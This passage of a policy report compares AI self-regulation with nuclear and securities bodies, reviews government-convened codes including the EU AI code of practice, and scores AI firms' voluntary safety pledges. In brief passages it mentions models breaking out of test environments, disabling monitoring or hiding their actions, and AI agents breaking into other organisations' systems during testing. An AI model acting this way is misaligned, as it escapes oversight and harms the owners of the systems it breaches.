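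In November 2024 a federal appeals court limited FINRA's strongest sanction, expulsion. It barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision, as Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. The court relied on a constitutional principle that limits Congress's power to delegate government authority to private bodies. In April 2026 a district judge rejected most of Alpine's broader challenge, and Alpine plans to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). If Congress wanted a private AI regulator that could shut companies out of the market, it would probably have to give a public agency the final decision.

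### Does AI meet the same conditions?

| Condition | Nuclear power | Securities | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 3,200 | Six signed the accord, but others build advanced models |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Moderate | Partial |
| Measurable failure | Emergency shutdowns, radiation doses | Trading records, customers' losses | Some incidents; tests that go out of date |
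| Power to exclude | Suspension from INPO, which puts insurance at risk | Expulsion, subject to SEC review | None |
| Public regulator | Can shut a plant | Can punish firms and FINRA itself | Can test models but not stop a release |
| Insurance | One main insurer, which relies on INPO | Not central | No equivalent |
| Outsiders | Cannot run a US plant without a licence | Cannot serve US customers without registering | Can offer models from abroad or for download |

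FINRA, with 3,200 member firms, shows that self-regulation can work in a large industry if the law compels firms to join. INPO's methods suit a small industry better, because the heads of six AI companies could easily meet and compare results. But a body with few members would find it harder to expel one. If FINRA expels a brokerage, that firm's customers will find another. An AI regulator that expelled Google would lose much of its income and could no longer monitor one of the most important developers.

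AI companies share a reputation to some extent, because a serious accident at one might lead voters to demand strict rules for all of them. But they also compete for the same customers, so an accident at one could bring business to the others. Most US utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and could not win customers from the owner of Three Mile Island. They also shared the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, whereas no similar arrangement makes Anthropic pay for damage caused by one of OpenAI's models.

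The utilities also had reason to believe the public might turn against nuclear power altogether. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan later spurred Germany to close all its reactors. AI executives have much less reason to fear a complete shutdown, especially after the president promised not to limit the technology.

Meltdowns are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so INPO also counts smaller failures that might lead to one. It aims to halve significant events from their 2021 level, and admits that this is proving difficult. An AI regulator could similarly count how often models break out of test environments or disable their monitoring. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and report every one. Even then, the count might be too low, because a capable model might hide what it had done.

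The largest difference is what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate. A utility that ignored INPO would risk losing its insurance and draw attention from an agency that could close its plant. An expelled broker loses its business. One of the companies planning SAFA, the proposed standards body, could leave it and keep selling its models.

The government could penalize companies for leaving an industry safety body even if it didn't write detailed safety rules itself. The oil-spill commission suggested a way to do this for offshore drilling. Companies need federal leases to drill offshore, so the government could give leases only to members of an industry safety institute. It could similarly limit AI contracts to members of such a body, though this would have little effect on companies that don't want government contracts.

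Foreign rivals and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If US law required testing before distribution, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply. But no regulator can recall a model once people have copied it, and a government could build a dangerous model for its own army without selling it.

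Nuclear companies have made some progress in regulating themselves across borders. INPO runs the World Association of Nuclear Operators' Atlanta centre, whose members include companies from China, Romania and South Africa. Reactor operators from rival countries let each other's experts inspect their plants because an accident in one country can damage the industry in another. But INPO reports that US export controls have in recent years restricted what it can share. AI companies would probably face tighter restrictions, because details of how a model works could help a foreign competitor build a better one.

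### Where the FINRA comparison holds and where it breaks

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an AI version of FINRA, and people who disagree on many other issues praised the idea. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body, which the SEC would oversee.

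The comparison works well for money and expertise. Testing frontier models requires highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. FINRA spent about $1.7 billion in 2025 without taxpayer money, which suggests that an industry can pay for serious supervision. Industry funding creates a conflict of interest, but FINRA also shows how to limit it by having a public agency review the private regulator's fees, rules and punishments.

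FINRA is a weaker model for the work an AI regulator would do. It mostly checks whether firms have followed established rules, such as those on handling customers' money. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a new product was safe before its release, often without an agreed test. INPO's inspectors do something closer to this when they judge how well a plant would cope with an emergency. A broker can also repay a customer for a bad trade, whereas a developer could not undo a biological attack that its model had made possible.

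The large developers creating SAFA could also write standards that are too expensive for smaller rivals to meet. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Securities law reduces this danger by forbidding FINRA from burdening competition unnecessarily, and smaller firms can object when the SEC publishes a proposed rule. SAFA could give smaller developers seats on its board, but without a public agency to review its standards, they would have nowhere to appeal if the other members outvoted them.

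INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because lobbying could damage its credibility. The oil-spill commission therefore argued that the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association with a record of opposing safety rules, should not control the oil industry's new safety body. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that association anyway. SAFA's founders could avoid this problem by keeping SAFA separate from their lobbying.

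Hassabis's plan also differs from FINRA's history in that it would start with a voluntary stage. Dealers formed NASD, FINRA's predecessor, after Congress had created the SEC and passed a law setting out the association's powers and duties. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary stage but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to the compulsory stage, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

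In 2004 the SEC covered a gap in the law with a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Several of the banks, including Bear Stearns, badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to their mortgage investments. In 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

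## What happens when a government convenes the drafting of a code?

US nuclear utilities and stockbrokers set up their own bodies to write their rules. A government can instead invite companies, campaigners and academics to write a code together. The US Commerce Department tried this for privacy from 2012. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did it for online disinformation in 2018 and AI in 2024.

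| | App privacy (US) | Facial recognition (US) | Disinformation (EU) | General-purpose AI (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Convener** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Who wrote the text** | A few trade associations and advocacy groups | Trade associations, by the end | Platforms and advertisers at first; campaigners joined later | 13 independent experts |
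| **Who could block it** | Nobody knew; the voting rules were unclear | Nobody clearly; the aim was consensus | Companies; critics could only comment on the first version | The Commission and member states, but no company |
| **Deadline** | None | None | July 2018 for the first version | 2 May 2025 |
| **If talks failed** | Nothing changed | Nothing changed | The Commission might propose a law | Legal duties applied anyway |
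| **Result** | A draft for testing, 2013 | Non-binding advice, 2016 | A vague code in 2018, a detailed one in 2022, a formal place under EU law in 2025 | A code that companies can use to show they obey the law, 2025 |

### Privacy talks with nothing to fall back on

In February 2012 the White House published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles it asked Congress to make law. It also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to convene talks that would turn the principles into codes for particular industries. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* describes the agency's job as helping participants find compromises "rather than substituting its own judgment". Officials could host the meetings and publish the drafts, but they could not settle disputes.

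The first talks, on how mobile apps tell people about the data they collect, took a year, although they were supposed to be easy. The draft code called for a short notice listing the sensitive data an app collected, such as health or location information, and the kinds of company that received it. At the final meeting in July 2013, two participants fully endorsed the draft, 20 supported it, 17 wanted further consideration and one objected, according to Benton's *Some privacy advocates question mobile apps agreement*. Those who supported the draft did not have to adopt it.

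Campaigners disagreed about the draft. The World Privacy Forum, which had helped to write it, called it an "incremental and positive step forward" in *WPF supports NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013). The Consumer Federation of America found a serious gap, according to BNA's *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code Seen As Unfinished Product*. An app had to disclose that it shared data with an advertising network unless both belonged to the same corporate group, so a company large enough to own both could share data between them without disclosing it.

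The talks also failed to bring out what the industry knew. In *Head in the Digital Sand*, Chester (2013) complained that Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon offered no insight into their own practices. This is a critic's account, since Chester ran a campaign group that took part in the talks. But it points to a real weakness, because companies' inside knowledge is a main reason for letting them help write a code.

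Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, attributes the companies' reluctance to the lack of a *penalty default*, a rule that takes effect if the parties fail to agree and that at least one of them dislikes enough to bargain seriously. The US had little federal privacy law, so a company that refused to compromise could carry on as before.

Agreeing to a code could expose a company to a legal risk that it would avoid by refusing. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. In comments to NTIA, the legal scholars Rubinstein and Hirsch warned that some firms would not join because doing so would increase their risk of enforcement.

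### The campaigners who walked out

NTIA's second talks, on facial recognition, began in February 2014. Sixteen months later, nine advocacy groups left together. In a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), they said the industry's representatives could not agree on "any concrete scenario" in which a company should need a person's permission. The groups had proposed, as a minimum, that people should be able to walk down a street without an unknown company tracking them and identifying them by name.

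Industry representatives thought the talks could still succeed. AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) quotes an industry group that expected agreement on transparency, data security and control over sharing facial data with outsiders. Such an agreement would have governed what companies did with facial data after identifying people, but the campaigners wanted a say in whether companies could identify people at all.

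Some companies were already more careful than the trade associations that negotiated for them. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the campaigners who left, told Computerworld that most leading companies turned on facial recognition only if a customer chose it, partly because of state laws. Illinois had required consent since 2008. The associations may have taken a weaker position because they also had to speak for their least willing members. A government that invites only associations may therefore get a weaker code than the leading companies would accept.

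The talks continued after the walkout, and in June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on a draft presented by two trade bodies, NetChoice and the International Biometrics Industry Association. According to U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), the document merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" issues such as whether people had enrolled voluntarily. An advertising association was more positive, telling Next TV that the talks had taught it more about consumers' expectations (*Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*).

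Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, concluded that companies had "no incentive" to accept limits and that Congress should legislate. Yet Congress never passed the White House's privacy principles, and there is little sign that it would have without the talks, so the talks probably did not replace a good federal law. But they took up years of work by small campaign groups that could have spent the time on state legislatures, where laws were more likely. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois consent law.

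### The disinformation code and X's departure

In April 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms and advertisers to write a code against disinformation by July. European elections were a year away, and the Commission warned that it might propose a law if the results were unsatisfactory. It had good reason to try a code first, because much disinformation is legal and a law against it could leave officials deciding what is true.

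Platforms and advertising associations wrote the code. A separate Sounding Board of journalists, academics, fact-checkers and consumer representatives could comment on it but not change it. When the code appeared in September, the board said it contained no clear commitments, no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed it the following month.

The code's main benefit was the information companies disclosed under it. Before the elections, they sent the Commission monthly reports, which it published. The reports described actions such as removing fake accounts, but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether disinformation had fallen. In 2020 the Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly and had no shared definitions or indicators.

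A much more detailed version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 34 signatories, including fact-checkers and campaign groups. By then the EU had nearly finished the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as those to elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Companies that negotiated the new code knew it could soon help them show they were obeying a law.

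Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought and would soon rename X, left the code in May 2023. The DSA began to apply to the company three months later. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its verification badges, for faults in its public advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data. The code had also covered political advertising and researchers' access, so leaving it did not free X from legal duties in those areas. But the Commission did not fine X for leaving the code or for the spread of false claims.

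In July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the DSA. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors must now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed. If a platform refuses to join without a proper explanation, the Commission can also take that into account.

Companies became more selective as the code gained legal weight. Each platform could choose which commitments to accept, and Google told the Commission before the code's status changed that it would drop those on fact-checking. Rubinstein and Hirsch described a similar problem. A promise that a regulator can enforce is worth more to the public, but a company has more reason not to make it. The DSA limits the damage because its duties apply whether or not a platform signs the code.

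### Drafting the AI code

The EU passed its AI law before it convened the drafting of the code. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

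These duties are broad. For example, a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not explain in detail how. The Act required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to get a code written within nine months. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. If companies made the talks fail, they would still have the duties and could lose their influence over the details.

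The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one group, to lead four working groups and write the text. Almost 430 organisations and individuals responded to a consultation, according to the European Commission, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. Participants included developers, smaller companies that build on others' models, academics and campaigners.

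Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office gave all participants in the drafting what the European Commission called "high-level" minutes of these workshops. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, which forbids people to reveal who said what, so campaigners could learn that developers objected to a measure but not which company had objected. A reason for this privacy is that developers may talk more openly about weaknesses in their models if competitors and journalists can't quote them. But the workshops also gave the companies a second chance to influence the text, in meetings where their critics could not reply.

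The experts published three drafts before the final text.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Broad outline, with many details left open |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Clearer wording, more detail, and more allowance for smaller developers |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Shorter structure with 16 safety commitments; some risks became optional to assess |
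| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters, with ten safety commitments |

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 to ten, but the drafters merged several of them, so the lower count is poor evidence that the code became weaker. The change in how it treated discrimination is better evidence. Early drafts required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested.

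The final code restored part of what they wanted. It requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and other systemic risks, but lets them judge which are serious enough to pursue. Every developer must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

Companies and the US government pressed for a lighter code. Senior executives at Google and Meta publicly attacked the drafts in early 2025, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object. In early July, European companies including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral asked the EU to delay important parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the code appeared a week later.

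It is hard to tell how much the lobbying changed the text, because a shorter code also suited small developers and the officials who would have to check compliance. Once the AI Act had passed, a code could no longer prevent it, so companies that wanted lighter duties had to seek a more lenient interpretation or a delay like the one they requested.

### Who signed, and what they gained

Most of the leading Western developers signed. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the European code but not the White House accord. Of the accord's six signatories, only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole European code. No major Chinese developer is on the European list.

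Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The objection is serious because a code that adds duties to a law could let unelected experts legislate. The counterargument is that the Act's duties are so general that any useful guidance has to add detail. A company that thinks the code goes too far can also decline to sign and show another way that it obeys the Act.

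Meta's refusal to sign did not stop the code or weaken it for others. In Manzini's bargaining model, the most hostile firm largely sets the terms. Here no company had that power, because the experts could finish the text without any company's signature. The companies still had some influence as a group, since a code that nobody signed would have embarrassed the Commission.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its legal duties on transparency and copyright. Outlook Business reports that xAI considered the rules in those two areas harmful. Splitting the code into chapters allowed xAI to accept the safety rules despite objecting to the copyright ones. Letting developers pick individual safety measures, as platforms could with the disinformation code, would be a greater concern because they could leave out the most expensive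 ones.

Signing makes compliance easier to prove. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign has to explain its own methods, and officials may ask more questions about them. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

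Signing the code does not give companies immunity, or even a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. According to the EU AI Office (2024), only a formal European standard should create that presumption, once one exists. Companies that want the strongest legal protection therefore have a reason to help write the standard, and critics will need to follow that work as closely as they followed the code.

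The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies were under pressure, because refusing meant more work and more uncertainty. But their duties came from a law that elected governments and the European Parliament had passed, and a large company could refuse to sign, as Meta did, and still operate in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine AI developers during the first year of their new duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The AI Office has opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

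The AI Office began to use its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests indicate that officials now expect companies to have done the necessary paperwork and either signed the code or found another way to comply with its chapters.

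The summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were a harder test of the code. Both companies had signed all of it a year earlier, so signing was clearly not enough to prevent such failures. Brando Benifei, a lawmaker who helped lead work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers when OpenAI disclosed the breach in July.

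In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual sales.

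The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The code supports a broad view of the companies' responsibilities, since it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But if a court decided that the Act did not cover such tests, the Commission probably could not fine a company for breaking only the code, so the code would protect least against accidents like these.

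Officials are also still working out what some commitments mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to divide responsibility for risk inside a company. Each developer must say who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures that it is effective. These roles resemble the four layers of controls in the White House accord, but in the EU a company must also describe the division in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. A regulator can ask for proof that it has done so.

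It is less certain whether the regulator can check that proof. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about test results and the computing power used for training. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to have a larger role in setting safety standards, alongside government oversight.

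### Conditions for a useful drafting process

Companies had much less to lose by refusing to agree in the US privacy talks than in the drafting of the EU's AI code. The most important condition for a useful code seems to be that companies have a lot to lose if they don't agree to one, and the disinformation code offers the best evidence for this. Much the same companies, dealing with the same convener, made vague promises in 2018, when a law was only a possibility, and much more detailed ones in 2022, when the DSA was almost ready. But by 2022 the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also increased concern about disinformation, and campaigners had joined the drafting.

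It also helps if the drafter does not have to comply with the code. Independent experts can include a measure that every company dislikes, and no single company can hold up the text. But a neutral drafter cannot make companies adopt the result. The World Wide Web Consortium, a private standards body, ran talks on "Do Not Track", a proposed browser setting that would tell websites not to follow a user around the internet. The law professor Peter Swire helped chair the talks for a time. Tene and Hughes, in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, describe a long and hostile process that always risked becoming irrelevant because industry might not take part. A leading advertising alliance left the talks in 2013.

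Outsiders need access to drafts while there is still time to change them, and that access is most useful when someone other than the companies decides what to do with the criticism. In the facial recognition talks, outsiders had access but could do little except leave, because companies had no reason to compromise. In the AI talks, members of parliament who noticed the change on discrimination could appeal to drafters who did not work for the developers.

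A deadline can stop companies from drawing out the talks, but only if something happens on that date. The facial recognition talks had no firm deadline and lasted more than two years. The AI code was ten weeks late, but it still arrived before the legal duties began on 2 August 2025. The tight schedule also made it easier for a company with a large legal department to comment than for a small charity, because participants received the second draft just before Christmas and had until 15 January to respond in writing.

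Finally, published reports let outsiders see whether signatories keep their promises. The disinformation code did this better than the AI code. AI developers send detailed safety reports to the AI Office but must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the AI Office lacks the staff to read the reports closely, few other people will be able to do so. The White House accord, which Mark Zuckerberg first drafted, had no deadlines until December 2026 and still has no default that companies would want to avoid.

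These cases can show that some conditions are not enough by themselves. The facial recognition talks failed despite open access, and a deadline did not produce a strong disinformation code in 2018. Even an explicit threat can fail, as it did with the British pub companies.

The cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. The AI code had a law behind it, independent drafters and a deadline, so nobody can separate their effects. The cases also do not show that a better drafting process leads to safer conduct. Researchers could study Responsible Care because thousands of chemical plants had to report their emissions. A similar study of the AI code would be difficult because there are only a few frontier AI developers, most of the Western ones signed, and they do not publish comparable records of how often their models cause harm.

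## Have AI companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments?

Researchers lack comparable records of harm, so they have compared AI companies' published safety reports and policies with what the companies promised at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Nearly every company reports what its models can do, which also helps sell the models. The companies did worse on more expensive promises. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause work on a model that became too dangerous.

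### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- *red-team* their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave;
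- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect their unreleased *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
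- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of the wording was vague and that the White House set up no way to monitor progress. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

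The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later.

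Each company promised to publish a *safety framework* before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to explain whether governments and other outsiders helped assess their models. Companies could change their approach later if they gave their reasons publicly.

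Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. But he said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

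### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

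The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, but none met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. They did so through agreements that let the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their models.

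The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Low scores do not prove poor security, because a company may reasonably keep quiet about its defences. But for each question about weight security, at least one company could answer yes, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Some high scores are misleading too. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies received the points automatically because they did not make audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%. The promise to "protect children" is so broad that a company can keep it with one good project. Meta earned the point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

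The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Members averaged 74% and other companies 41%. The association may have helped, since it publishes advice on safety practices. But its members are also large developers, whose work fits the commitments well, while some of the other signatories mostly build products on other companies' models. The same selection problem complicated the studies of Responsible Care, although here it makes the association look better.

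The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed. A company could earn points for work it was already doing, so Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done and whether the commitments led them to change anything.

### Late and missing safety frameworks

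The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled soon after the February 2025 deadline, includes frameworks from ten of the 16 original signatories, though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither had a framework for severe risks from frontier models. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

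Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed the deadline and still had no full public framework in the summer of 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most advanced models to give officials a framework, so regulators may see more than the public does.

The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, also assessed the content of the frameworks and concluded that ten of the 16 signatories had not fully met the Seoul commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company.

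A longer study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reached a similar conclusion. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

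These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear power companies have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not cover internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less on oversight by a board risk committee. The White House accord of 2026 called for both an internal checking team and a board committee, so it may require some companies to make real changes.

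Outside review was more common but often narrow. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's certification had the same weakness. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on this criterion for promising annual external audits, though SaferAI, which ran the study, had helped write G42's framework.

### Broader indices

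Two regular indices cover more than the government-backed promises. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

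Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had changed the questions, made several of them harder, and added companies, such as xAI, that scored poorly. The fall therefore does not mean that companies became a third less open, but some did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

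The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including Google and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, publishing scores can put pressure on the worst performers without pushing the leaders much further.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, the best grade was a D+.

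These grades depend more on judgement than the other scores do, because each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks, and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that release open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

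The same company can do well in one study and badly in another, as the table shows.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Place among nine companies (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
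| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how closely a written policy matched good practice in more mature industries.

All these studies rely mainly on documents, so they will underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one with a detailed policy. The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire, but only five of the nine completed it, and their answers were self-reported. Researchers would need access to a company's staff and internal records to learn whether managers had ever postponed a launch because of a bad test result.

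Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two companies in the 2026 index, were also the two that disclosed that year that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. They may have had more incidents because their models were more capable, or they may have been more willing to report them. Either way, ranking high in the index did not mean a company would avoid serious failures.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

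Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat competing models on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a *model card*, its name for a system card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break the company's promises at the White House and in Seoul.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
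|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental" |
| 2 April | Told reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific tests and mentioned unnamed "third-party external testers" |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report |
| August | Named some of the outside testers to a journalist |

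Google said in early April that the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said the company released such models in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a model card when the finished product came out. But by then Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published in April, set out a similar policy for longer reports, under which the company would publish one detailed technical report per model family after making the family generally available.

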